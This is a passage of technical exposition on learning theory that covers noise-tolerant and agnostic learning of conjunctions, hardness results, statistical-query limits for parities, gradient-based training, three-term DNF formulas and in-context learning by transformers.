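Elimination would delete x1 the first time x1 was false in an example labelled yes. The statistical learner keeps x1 because this is expected to happen in 5% of examples. If η is unknown, the learner can run the procedure for many possible values of η and choose the resulting rule that disagrees least with fresh data.

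With known η, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

m ≥ 8n² ln(4n/δ) / ((1 − 2η)²ε²)

examples are enough to estimate all 2n values. For n = 100 and 10% noise this is about 530 million. The learner needs so many because, like the textbook proof for elimination, it gives each literal an equal share of the permitted error, and it must measure shares of 0.025% against a background of random flips. It needs far more data than the learner that minimises disagreements, but only polynomial time.

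The method extends to any statistical query. With labels written as 1 and −1, Q(x, y) splits into a part that does not depend on y and a part proportional to y. Random flips leave the average of the first part unchanged and multiply the average of the second by 1 − 2η, so the learner can correct the second average by dividing it by 1 − 2η. Every class that statistical-query algorithms learn efficiently is therefore efficiently learnable under random noise. These algorithms can efficiently learn halfspaces but not parity, the subject of the next section, even though parity is easy to learn from correct labels.

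### What agnostic learning costs in examples

Random noise is unrealistic because it affects every kind of input equally. In the agnostic setting, the labels can be wrong in any pattern, and we compare the learner's error with opt, the lowest error of any function in the class.

The first section used Hoeffding's inequality to show that on the order of 1/ε² examples are enough, whatever the pattern of wrong labels. For conjunctions over 100 inputs, about 92,000 examples are enough, 40 times as many as in the realizable setting.

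Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic about accurate rules. The training error of a rule with true error p typically varies by about √(p(1 − p)/m). After 10,000 examples that is half a percentage point for a rule that is wrong half the time, but a tenth of a point for one that is wrong 1% of the time. The extra cost of agnostic learning should therefore shrink as opt does. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, found a learner that achieves this for every class of finite VC dimension d. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error exceeds opt by at most a constant times

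√(opt · (d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

No learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, even one that uses randomness or outputs rules from outside the class. If opt is below ε, the number of examples needed has the same order as in the realizable setting, and the 1/ε² growth appears only as opt rises above ε. Minimising training error, the usual method, comes close to this bound, but its guarantee contains extra logarithms.

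The learner predicts a missing label by considering both ways of filling it in. The 2^m possible labelings of m inputs are the corners of a cube, and two labelings that differ in one place share an edge. Before seeing any labels, the learner marks one end of every edge. To predict one label from the other m − 1, it finds the edge joining the two possible completions and chooses the marked end. If we hide each label in turn, the number of wrong predictions equals the number of edges at the true corner whose marked end is the other one. Mathiasen and colleagues prove that some marking keeps this number at or below

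k + 120√(dk) + 7202d

at every corner, where k is the number of mistakes that the best rule in the class makes on that labelling. An earlier construction had a coefficient larger than 1 on k, so its error could be several times opt. The final learner averages such predictions over growing parts of the sample and rounds the result to yes or no.

The constant in the published guarantee is 7 × 10^8. For conjunctions over 100 inputs with opt = 10%, the guarantee requires about 2 × 10^21 examples to ensure an excess error of at most 5%, while the bound from counting the possible conjunctions requires 92,000.

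A learner can do better still when the correct label is a fixed function of the input, though not one in the class. A label that it has seen once is then certain, and it can memorise it. In November 2026, Ben-David and colleagues combined memorisation with minimising training error. The number of examples their learner needs depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. Leaving δ and logarithms aside, it is of order

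K^(1/3) d^(2/3) / ε,

and for some classes no learner can improve on this. It grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but the gain disappears for large input spaces. The always-yes and always-no conjunctions disagree on all 2^n inputs, so for n = 100 the factor K^(1/3) is about 10^10. Two thresholds on a line disagree on infinitely many numbers, and for classes of infinite diameter an earlier lower bound of order ln(1/δ)/ε² applies. Memorisation cannot help there, because nearly all the relevant inputs may be ones the learner has not seen.

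### Finding a good rule becomes hard

The difference between 2,290 and 92,000 examples matters little in practice, but the difference in computing time is enormous. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) prove that for every constant ε > 0, even if some conjunction fits a fraction 1 − ε of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that fits a fraction 1/2 + ε. For example, even if a conjunction is right on 99% of the data, it is hard to find a halfspace that is right on 51%. Always answering yes or always answering no, whichever is better, is right on at least 50%. The result applies to the Perceptron, Winnow, support vector machines and any other method that outputs a halfspace. If labels are instead flipped at random, conjunctions can be learned efficiently at any constant noise rate below one half.

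The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of giving each point in a network one of R labels, subject to constraints between linked points. Each point gets a block of R inputs, one for each label. A disjunction that takes one input from each block describes a labelling of the network, and if the labelling satisfies nearly all the constraints, the disjunction fits nearly all the examples. The result for conjunctions follows by swapping yes and no. Feldman and colleagues construct positive and negative examples that match in their first four moments, meaning the average, the variance and the next two statistics in that series. A halfspace that spreads its weight over many inputs then has nearly the same distribution of weighted sums on both kinds of example, so it cannot separate them. A halfspace that does better than guessing must put large weights on a few inputs, and those inputs give labels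 that satisfy a substantial share of the constraints.

This leaves open whether a learner could succeed by outputting some other kind of rule. The known hardness results all rely on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, and they share one argument. No learner can predict random labels better than by guessing, so a learner that beats guessing whenever a halfspace nearly fits the data can distinguish such data from data with random labels. Learning is therefore hard if distinguishing them is hard.

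Daniely's version uses random K-XOR formulas, in which each constraint requires either an odd or an even number of its K literals to be true. In a random formula with many constraints, every assignment satisfies only about half of them. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random formulas from formulas in which some assignment satisfies nearly all constraints, even when the number of constraints is a fairly large power of n. If an assignment satisfies every constraint, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly, so the difficulty comes from the few violated constraints. Under this assumption, for any constant c, no polynomial-time learner for Boolean inputs can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 − 1/n^c, even if the best halfspace is wrong on only an arbitrarily small constant fraction of the data.

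Tiegel's *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from an assumption that cryptographers already rely on. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, and the assumption is that even approximating the length of the shortest vector is hard for some lattices. Tiegel's inputs lie on thin, evenly spaced parallel sheets stacked along a hidden direction, with sheets of positive and negative examples alternating. The examples look like Gaussian noise with random labels to a learner that doesn't know the direction, but a polynomial that changes sign between neighbouring sheets labels nearly all of them correctly. Treating each product of coordinates in the polynomial as a new coordinate turns the polynomial into a halfspace in many more dimensions.

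An efficient algorithm exists when the best halfspace is wrong on at most about a (log n)/n fraction of the data. Daniely's and Tiegel's results make it unlikely that any efficient algorithm can handle a constant fraction.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results in computer science depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) counts all the satisfying assignments of a formula. Its running time is

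2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). The exponent is smaller than any constant multiple of n but larger than n^0.99 once n is large enough.

None of the three hardness results above assumed ETH. Feldman and colleagues need only P ≠ NP, which remains open. The refutation of ETH does weaken what their theorem implies about running time, because a lower bound for 3-SAT carries over to every problem that encodes it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) suggests replacing ETH with the still plausible assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. If an encoding turns a formula of size s into a learning problem of size s^b, this assumption still rules out learning in time 2^(N^a) on problems of size N whenever a < 1/b.

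Daniely's assumption excludes only polynomial-time algorithms, and the new algorithms are far slower. Tiegel's assumption excludes algorithms that take time 2^(n^δ) for any constant δ < 1. The new method would be too slow to contradict this even if it solved lattice problems as fast as it solves 3-SAT. It may not transfer to lattice problems at all, because the new bounds give no improvement for a problem that needs on the order of n log n variables when written as 3-SAT, according to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026).

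The refutation has no effect on practical computation either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

### The fastest known algorithms

A learner that takes more than polynomial time can still run much faster than one that tries all 3^n conjunctions. In 2008 Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio published L1 polynomial regression. With labels written as 0 and 1, the algorithm uses linear programming to find the polynomial p of degree at most D that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the sample. It then outputs yes wherever p(x) is at least some cut-off t between 0 and 1.

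If a polynomial of degree D stays within ε of the best conjunction on every input, its average distance from the labels is at most opt + ε. The fitted polynomial p has an average distance no larger than this. If the threshold t is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability of an error on an example is at most |p(x) − y|, so some t gives a training error of at most opt + ε. The sample size and running time are about n^O(D).

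A conjunction outputs yes only when the number of its false literals is 0, so the polynomial must be near 1 when this number is 0 and near 0 when it is anything from 1 to n. Chebyshev polynomials, which stay small over a long interval and then rise as steeply as possible, do this with degree of order √n. No polynomial of much lower degree can. L1 regression therefore takes time 2^(about √n), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

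For 17 years nobody published anything faster. In April 2025 Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, reduced the exponent to about n^(1/3), and Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, obtained the same bound independently. Chen and colleagues' algorithm begins with something close to elimination on a tiny sample:

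1. Draw n^(1/3) examples and continue only if all are labelled yes. Hope that the best conjunction also outputs yes on all of them. If it does, its literals involve only inputs whose value is the same in all the examples.
2. Keep the part of the input space that differs from the first example on at most n^(2/3) of those constant inputs. There, at most n^(2/3) literals of the best conjunction can be false, so a polynomial of degree about √(n^(2/3)) = n^(1/3) is enough.
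3. Run L1 regression on this part and output no everywhere else.
4. Repeat many times and choose the rule that does best on fresh data.

An attempt succeeds with probability at least about ε^(2n^(1/3)). If an example is labelled yes and satisfies the best conjunction with probability below ε, always answering no is already good enough. Otherwise each draw is such an example with probability at least ε, which gives a lower bound on the chance that the hope in step 1 comes true. The sample must also leave few such examples outside the region in step 2. As long as those outside make up more than a fraction ε of all examples, the next draw is one of them with probability at least ε, and it then removes more than n^(2/3) of the constant inputs. This can happen fewer than n^(1/3) times before no constant inputs are left.

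The size n^(2/3) balances the number of lucky draws against the degree of the polynomial. If the region allowed r differences, the learner would need about n/r lucky draws and a polynomial of degree √r, and these are equal at r = n^(2/3). The algorithm is still far from practical, because for 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.05 the guarantee requires about 10^26 attempts, each with its own regression.

Learners limited to correlational queries, which measure only how often a given rule agrees with the labels, need on the order of 2^√n queries or comparably fine accuracy. Both algorithms also avoid this limit. Chen and colleagues' learner does so by choosing its region from the inputs alone. Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a version of their algorithm that uses general statistical queries, which proved that these are much more powerful than correlational queries for agnostic learning. The best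 known lower bound for general statistical queries is only about n^(log(1/ε)), so a much faster algorithm may exist.

Restricting the distribution of inputs makes the problem far easier. If the inputs are Gaussian, L1 regression learns halfspaces in time n^O(1/ε²), and Tiegel shows that little improvement is possible under the lattice assumption. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) achieves nearly the same running time when an adversary replaces a fraction η of the training examples, inputs as well as labels. Minimising training error can then give an error of 2η, because the rule may be wrong on η of the clean examples that remain and on all those the adversary removed. The paper's learner, which also receives clean unlabelled inputs, achieves η + ε by outputting a rule that makes some predictions at random.

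### Why a faster algorithm would also learn DNF formulas

A DNF formula joins s conjunctions with "or". How fast a learner can find one from correctly labelled examples is one of the oldest open questions in learning theory. A faster algorithm for agnostically learning conjunctions would also give a faster algorithm for learning DNF formulas from such examples.

Suppose the labels come from a DNF formula with s conjunctions, and a fraction P of the examples is positive. Each positive example satisfies at least one of the conjunctions, so one of them outputs yes on at least 1/s of the positive examples. It never outputs yes on a negative example, because then the whole formula would. Its error is therefore at most P(1 − 1/s), which is below 1/2 − 1/(4s) if P is at most 1/2 + 1/(4s). If P is larger, the empty conjunction, which always outputs yes, has an error below 1/2 − 1/(4s). So some conjunction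 always does slightly better than guessing, and the formula's labels can be treated as that conjunction's labels with nearly half of them wrong. An agnostic learner of conjunctions with ε = 1/(8s) therefore finds a rule with error at most 1/2 − 1/(8s).

Boosting turns such weak rules into an accurate one by running the learner repeatedly on reweighted examples and combining the results in a weighted vote. The argument above holds for every distribution, so the learner succeeds each time.

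With the 2025 algorithms this gives a DNF learner whose exponent is about n^(1/3), apart from factors logarithmic in n and s. That essentially matches the fastest known method, which Klivans and Servedio published in 2004, so a substantially smaller exponent for agnostic conjunctions would give a faster DNF learner than any now known. The same approach gives much faster learners on special distributions. *Agnostic Learning of Disjunctions on Symmetric Distributions* (2014) considers distributions in which the probability of an input depends only on how many 1s it contains. On these distributions, disjunctions can be learned agnostically in time n^O(log(1/ε)), and DNF formulas can be learned in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

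## Parity and three-term formulas: few examples suffice, but the rule is hard to find

Conjunctions and threshold functions are the standard first examples because, with correct labels, a modest number of examples is enough and a fast algorithm finds a rule that fits them. Parities and three-term formulas also need only a modest number of examples, but finding the rule can be hard. A parity outputs yes exactly when an odd number of chosen inputs are on. A fast algorithm finds it from correct labels, but one wrong label can ruin the result, and methods that learn from averages fail. A three-term formula joins three conjunctions with "or", and finding one that fits the data is NP-hard.

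A parity is determined by which of the n input bits it includes, so there are 2^n parities. For n = 100, the counting bound is 1,479 examples, compared with 2,290 for conjunctions. The VC dimension of parities is n, the same as for conjunctions. A parity outputs yes on the input whose only 1 is in position i exactly when it includes bit i, so the class shatters the n inputs of this form. The class cannot shatter a larger set, because that would take more than 2^n rules.

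### Solving for the rule

Let a_i be 1 if input i belongs to the true parity and 0 if not, and write the label y as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every example then gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0:

a1x1 + a2x2 + … + anxn = y.

Suppose n = 3 and the examples are 110 (yes), 011 (yes) and 111 (no). The equations, modulo 2, are a1 + a2 = 1, a2 + a3 = 1 and a1 + a2 + a3 = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the last gives a3 = 1. Then a2 = 0 and a1 = 1, so the rule is the parity of x1 and x3. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves such a system for 100 inputs in roughly a million steps.

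If all inputs are equally likely, very few examples determine the rule exactly. A wrong parity agrees with the true one on half of the inputs, so it fits m random examples with probability 1/2^m, and the union bound over all wrong parities gives a failure probability below 2^(n−m). For n = 100, 107 examples identify the rule with more than 99% probability. Under other distributions, several parities may fit the examples, but the bound for consistent rules still applies, so 1,479 examples are enough for 5% error.

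### One wrong label

If the label of 111 is wrongly recorded as yes, the last equation becomes a1 + a2 + a3 = 1. The solution is then a1 = 0, a2 = 1 and a3 = 0, so the learner outputs the rule "x2", which is wrong on half of all inputs. With many more examples than variables, a wrong label usually leaves the equations with no solution. This shows that some label is wrong but not which one.

If errors are rare, the learner can pick 100 examples whose equations have exactly one solution, solve them, and test the result on fresh data. This works if all 100 labels are correct, which happens 37% of the time with 1% random noise, once in about 38,000 attempts with 10% noise, and once in about three trillion with 25% noise. According to *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026), Gaussian elimination solves the problem in polynomial time for noise rates up to the order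 of (log n)/n, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for rates of order (log n)²/n.

*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) gives an algorithm for constant noise rates that is somewhat faster than trying all 2^n parities. Adding two examples modulo 2, input by input and label by label, gives another example of the same parity. The algorithm divides the inputs into blocks and adds pairs of examples that agree on a block, which makes that block all zeros. It repeats this until only one input is on, and the label of the sum then indicates whether that input belongs to the parity.

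Every addition makes the label less reliable. With 10% noise, a sum of eight labels is correct only 58% of the time, so the algorithm takes a majority vote over many such sums. Using about (log₂ n)/2 blocks limits each sum to about √n labels, but finding pairs that agree on a whole block then takes many more examples. The algorithm needs 2^O(n/log n) examples in total and runs in time polynomial in that number, as *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) notes. That paper gives the first subexponential algorithm for a related task, certifying that no parity fits randomly labelled data much better than guessing.

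Reyzin (2020) reports in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* that many researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists for learning noisy parities in general. Cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes that rely on variants of the problem.

### Why averages reveal so little

Statistical-query algorithms, which receive approximate averages instead of individual examples, tolerate random label noise. They cannot learn parities efficiently, even if all inputs are equally likely and every label is correct.

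If we write yes as −1 and no as 1, the label is χ_S(x), the product of (−1)^(x_i) over the set S of relevant inputs. For two different sets S and T, χ_S(x)χ_T(x) is the parity of the inputs that belong to exactly one of the sets. Under uniform inputs, the factors (−1)^(x_i) are independent and each averages 0, so this product also averages 0 and the two parities are uncorrelated. A learner that has found 49 of 50 relevant inputs therefore still has a rule that is wrong half the time, but a learner of conjunctions can test each literal separately.

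Any query Q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 can be written as A(x) + y·B(x). The average of A is the same for every parity, so only the correlation between B and the true parity, the average of B(x)χ_S(x), depends on S. The 2^n parities act as perpendicular unit vectors, and the correlations are the coordinates of B along them, so the squares of the correlations sum to at most the average of B², which is at most 1. Therefore at most 1/τ² parities have a correlation with B larger than the tolerance τ in absolute value. For all other parities, the average of A is an acceptable answer, so an oracle that always gives this answer rules out at most 1/τ² parities per query.

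If two parities remain, the learner outputs the same rule for both. They disagree on half of all inputs, so the output has an error of at least 25% for one of them. A learner that guarantees a lower error must rule out all parities but one, and the number of queries q must satisfy

q ≥ τ²(2^n − 1).

For n = 100 and τ = 0.001, this is about 1.3 × 10^24 queries, which would take 40 million years at a billion queries a second.

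Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model and proved that learning parities in it requires exponentially many queries or exponentially small tolerance. Reyzin's survey generalises the bound using the statistical-query dimension. This is the largest number d such that, under some distribution, the class contains d rules whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/d. For parities, d is 2^n and the VC dimension is n. No class can have a much larger gap, because a class of VC dimension n has statistical-query dimension at most 2^O(n).

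Learning parities from statistical queries is therefore strictly harder than learning them from noisy examples. Blum and colleagues showed this using parities that involve only the first log n · log log n inputs. Their algorithm learns these in polynomial time despite random noise, but no statistical query algorithm can learn them efficiently, because the number of candidate parities grows faster than any polynomial in n.

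### From queries to gradients

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The change to each weight w_j is proportional to the derivative of the average loss ℓ, and differentiating an average gives the average of the derivatives:

∂/∂w_j E[ℓ(f_w(x), y)] = E[∂ℓ(f_w(x), y)/∂w_j],

where f_w is the network with weights w and E is the average over the distribution. The right-hand side is the average of a function of one example and its label, so it is a statistical query. A million steps with a million weights make 10^12 queries. If the derivatives lie between −1 and 1 and the computer has them only to within 0.001, that is far too few to guarantee learning a parity of 100 inputs, whatever the architecture.

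Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, bounded the gradient directly. For a random parity of n inputs, the variance of the gradient over the choice of parity is at most

G²/2^n,

where G² bounds the average squared length of the derivative of the network's output. With 30 inputs, the typical difference that the choice of parity makes is at most G/32,768. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n units, which was wide enough to represent every parity. As n increased, accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell, and at around 30 inputs the networks did no better than guessing.

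These results do not prove that every form of gradient training fails. The lower bound depends on errors in the averages. With exact averages, a single query would be enough, because the learner could choose a function B that has a different correlation with each of the 2^n parities. Most of these correlations would differ by exponentially small amounts, so a tiny error would hide the answer. But the errors need not be adversarial. Reyzin reviews a theorem showing that learners also need on the order of 2^n examples in total when they receive the actual averages, over random samples, of functions whose only values are 1 and −1. A gradient can take many more than two values, so it can carry much more information about each example.

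Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of b examples, and whether the statistical-query lower bound applies to it depends on the batch size and on rounding. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, compared b with the precision ρ of gradients scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If b is well above (log n)/ρ², stochastic gradient descent can learn only what statistical queries can. If b is below 1/(8ρ), it can simulate any learning algorithm that uses examples, including Gaussian elimination. With ten bits of precision and n = 100, simulation is possible for batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the lower bound applies only to batches of many millions. Gradient descent on a fixed training set of m examples can simulate any such algorithm if ρ is below 1/(8m).

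Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, had already pointed out that the bound on the variance does not rule out learning parities by stochastic gradient descent, because a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs. But the networks that learn parities this way are highly artificial. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, describe them as having an architecture and starting weights that make them simulate a general-purpose computer running Gaussian elimination.

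The difficulty also depends on the inputs being uniformly distributed. Suppose each of 100 inputs is instead on independently with probability 1%, and the parity involves 50 of them. The average of y·(−1)^(x_i) is then 0.98^49, or 0.372, if input i belongs to the parity, and 0.98^51, or 0.357, if it does not. A hundred queries with a tolerance of 0.005, one for each input, are enough to find the rule.

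### Sparse parities and hidden progress

If the parity involves only k of the n inputs and k is small, there are far fewer candidates. For n = 30 and k = 4 there are 27,405 of them, and the counting bound gives 297 examples. A statistical-query learner that knows k still needs on the order of n^k queries for constant k and constant tolerance, but this is feasible for small n and k.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of small network on such parities, with n = 10 to 30 inputs of which k = 2 to 4 mattered. The networks received fresh random examples at every step. For every combination of settings, there was at least one learning rate at which at least 20% of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), close to the statistical-query limit, although nothing in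 the networks favoured rules with few relevant inputs. On larger problems the growth became steeper.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. This was probably not a random search that eventually got lucky, because such a search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the random starting weights and much less on which examples the network received.

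The gradient explains what happens before the error falls. Take inputs that are 1 or −1, a parity that is the product of the relevant inputs, and a single neuron whose weights all start at 1 and whose output is its weighted sum when that is positive and 0 otherwise. With a loss that rewards agreement between output and label, the derivative for weight i is minus the average of

χ_S(x) · x_i · [1 if the inputs sum to at least 0, otherwise 0].

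Multiplying the product by x_i leaves a parity of k − 1 inputs if input i is relevant, because x_i cancels, and a parity of k + 1 inputs if it is irrelevant. The bracket is essentially a majority vote, which is more strongly correlated with parities of k − 1 inputs than with parities of k + 1 inputs. The gradient is therefore larger for weights on relevant inputs, by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and roughly n^(k−1) examples suffice to detect the difference.

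In the experiments, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the error stayed flat. For an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate group of inputs, Barak and colleagues proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps spends nearly all its training time at an error of at least 49%. When they trained networks repeatedly on a limited set of examples, they also observed grokking, in which a network first fits the training examples and only much later generalises.

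### Learning one particular parity

The statistical-query bound shows that for every algorithm some parity is hard, but not which one. For example, an algorithm could succeed on the parity of all n inputs by always outputting that parity. Yet ordinary networks fail on it once n is moderately large.

Shoshani and Shamir proved a lower bound for learning each fixed parity with a network that has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network is trained by gradient descent on the exact average loss, with random Gaussian noise added at each step. The loss is minus the correlation between output and label, so it is 0 for an output of 0 and −1 for a perfect network. For a parity of k inputs, the loss after training is, with high probability, within e^(−k/18) of 0 unless the width, the number of steps or some other parameter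 is exponentially large in k, even though a network of width k + 1 could represent the parity perfectly.

The proof depends on how strongly a halfspace is correlated with a parity. The gradient for a neuron's weights is essentially the correlation between the parity and the halfspace on which the neuron is active. For random weights, the mean squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). Equal weights on the relevant inputs give a much larger correlation, but such weights are very rare. Training therefore behaves almost like a random walk driven by the added noise, and is very unlikely to reach the few places where the gradient is large.

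The theorem applies only to parities much larger than those on which networks fail in experiments. With 3,000 inputs, 3,000 hidden units, a noise level of 1 and a million steps, the parity must involve at least 2,264 inputs. Shoshani and Shamir obtained a similar result for a single neuron with squared loss. They left open whether the result extends to whole networks with squared loss, to other architectures and to stochastic gradient descent.

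Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, asked what makes training on parities slow. They studied tree tensor networks, which can represent parities. Each node of the tree applies a trainable function that is linear in each of its inputs separately. Furman and colleagues proved a result about local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. If the network can represent the target, every local minimum whose weights are the smallest that compute the network's current function has zero loss. Getting stuck at a bad local minimum of this kind therefore cannot explain why training on parities fails.

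The difficulty may instead come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads down. For the parity of n inputs, they found a saddle point θ₀ near which the loss L satisfies

L(θ) ≥ L(θ₀) − C‖θ − θ₀‖^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C. With 64 inputs the exponent is 33, so halving the distance from θ₀ makes this limit on the possible improvement about 8.6 billion times smaller. This shows that extremely flat regions exist, but not that training usually reaches them.

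### Three-term formulas and the colouring problem

A three-term formula, or three-term DNF, is a rule such as "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or x5". There are about 3^(3n) of them, because each of the three conjunctions has about 3^n possibilities. For n = 100, the counting bound gives 6,684 examples, about three times as many as for a single conjunction. But Pitt and Valiant showed in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that no polynomial-time algorithm properly learns even two-term formulas unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

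For three terms, the proof again encodes the problem of colouring a network with three colours. There is one input for each point:

- For each point v, the input that is 0 at v and 1 everywhere else is a positive example.
- For each link between u and v, the input that is 0 at u and v and 1 everywhere else is a negative example.

If the network has a valid colouring, a three-term formula fits these examples. Its red term requires x_v = 1 for every point v that is not red, and the other two terms are defined the same way. The positive example for a red point satisfies the red term. The negative example for a link satisfies no term, because for each colour at least one of the two linked points has a different colour.

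Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples gives a valid colouring if each point takes the colour of a term that its positive example satisfies. Suppose linked points u and v had the same colour. Their shared term would be true on both positive examples, so it could not contain x_u or x_v, each of which is 0 in one of them, or any negated literal, because every input is 1 in at least one of them. The negative example for the link would then satisfy the term, which is a contradiction. Colouring a network with two colours is easy, so the proof for two-term formulas starts from a harder colouring problem, in which a link can join more than two points.

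### Rewriting the formula as a conjunction

As with 0/1 weights, the hardness disappears if the learner may output a rule from a larger class. As Chan (2019), in *Proper vs Improper Learning*, explains, "or" distributes over "and", so

The three-term formula T1 or T2 or T3 is equivalent to the conjunction of all clauses (u or v or w), where u is a literal from T1, v from T2 and w from T3.

If one of the terms is true, all its literals are true, so every clause contains a true literal. If all three terms are false, each contains a false literal, and the clause made of those three literals is false. The formula at the start of the previous subsection becomes

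(x1 or x3 or x5) and (x1 or x4 or x5) and (x2 or x3 or x5) and (x2 or x4 or x5).

This is a 3-CNF, a conjunction of clauses with at most three literals each. The learner can treat every possible clause as a new input and run elimination on these inputs, which is Valiant's k-CNF algorithm with k = 3. If a network has no valid colouring, the learned 3-CNF may still fit the examples, because a 3-CNF need not be equivalent to any three-term formula.

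The drawback is the number of examples. With 100 inputs there are 1,313,600 different clauses, excluding those that contain both a literal and its negation. The output can contain any subset of them, so the counting bound rises to about 18 million examples, roughly 2,700 times the figure for three-term formulas.

Much of this increase is real and not just the result of a loose bound. Suppose the true rule always outputs yes, and the distribution gives probability one in a million to each of the 161,700 inputs with exactly three 0s, and the remaining probability to the all-ones input. If an input has its 0s at positions a, b and c, the clause (x_a or x_b or x_c) is false on that input and true on all the others. Elimination keeps this clause, and so wrongly outputs no on that input, until the input appears in the sample. After a million examples the expected error is still about 5.9%. A learner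 with unlimited computing time that outputs any three-term formula consistent with the data would need at most 6,684 examples on the same distribution.

The rewriting also makes three-term formulas learnable from statistical queries, and therefore from randomly mislabelled data, because the statistical method for conjunctions works equally well on clauses. This does not extend to formulas with many terms. The parity of x1, x2 and x3 is a four-term formula, with one term for each input that has an odd number of 1s. Likewise, a formula with n/2 terms can represent any parity of log₂ n inputs. With 128 inputs, 64 terms are enough to represent any of about 95 billion parities of seven inputs, which are pairwise uncorrelated under the uniform distribution. The number of such parities grows faster than any polynomial in n, so statistical queries cannot efficiently learn DNF formulas in general.

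## Neural networks trained on conjunctions, thresholds and other Boolean rules

Neural networks usually learn conjunctions easily, threshold functions with more difficulty and parities with the most, which is roughly the order the theory suggests. But high accuracy on a conjunction doesn't always mean that the network has learned it. If all inputs are equally likely, a conjunction of k literals is true for only one input in 2^k. With eight literals, a network that always outputs "false" is right 99.6% of the time without having identified any of them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the input distribution, choosing more balanced rules or comparing the network with a method that ignores the inputs.

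### Transformers that work out a new rule from examples

In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to act as learning algorithms. For each training sequence, they drew a random rule from a class such as conjunctions, labelled random inputs with it, and trained the transformer to predict each label from the input and the labelled examples before it. Training on conjunctions used about 1.3 million rules, a new one for each sequence. They then fixed the weights and tested the transformer on more random rules. There are about 23 trillion conjunctions over 28 input variables, so the test conjunctions were almost certainly new.

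Each of the 28 input variables had a 30% chance of appearing in a conjunction, so a typical conjunction had about eight literals. Random inputs rarely satisfy a conjunction that long, so a method that always outputs no would score well on them. The researchers therefore changed 30% of the inputs in each sequence to satisfy the conjunction, which lowers that method's score to about 70%.

The table compares the transformer with three other methods on the last example of each sequence. Nearest neighbour predicts from the labels of the most similar earlier inputs. The fresh network has one hidden layer and learns by gradient descent from the earlier examples of a single sequence, without prior training on other rules.

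| Class of rules | Inputs | Examples | Constant answer | Nearest neighbour | Fresh network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 69.9% | 81.3% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Three-term formulas | 28 | 100 | 55.6% | 80.4% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Majority of some of the inputs | 28 | 100 | 55.5% | 67.8% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Halfspaces with weights −1, 0 and 1 | 28 | 70 | 50.5% | 77.1% | 89.6% | 85.3% |
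| Parities of 2 inputs | 10 | 140 | 50.6% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 53.7% |
| Parities of 3 inputs | 20 | 140 | 50.0% | 55.3% | 50.2% | 49.1% |

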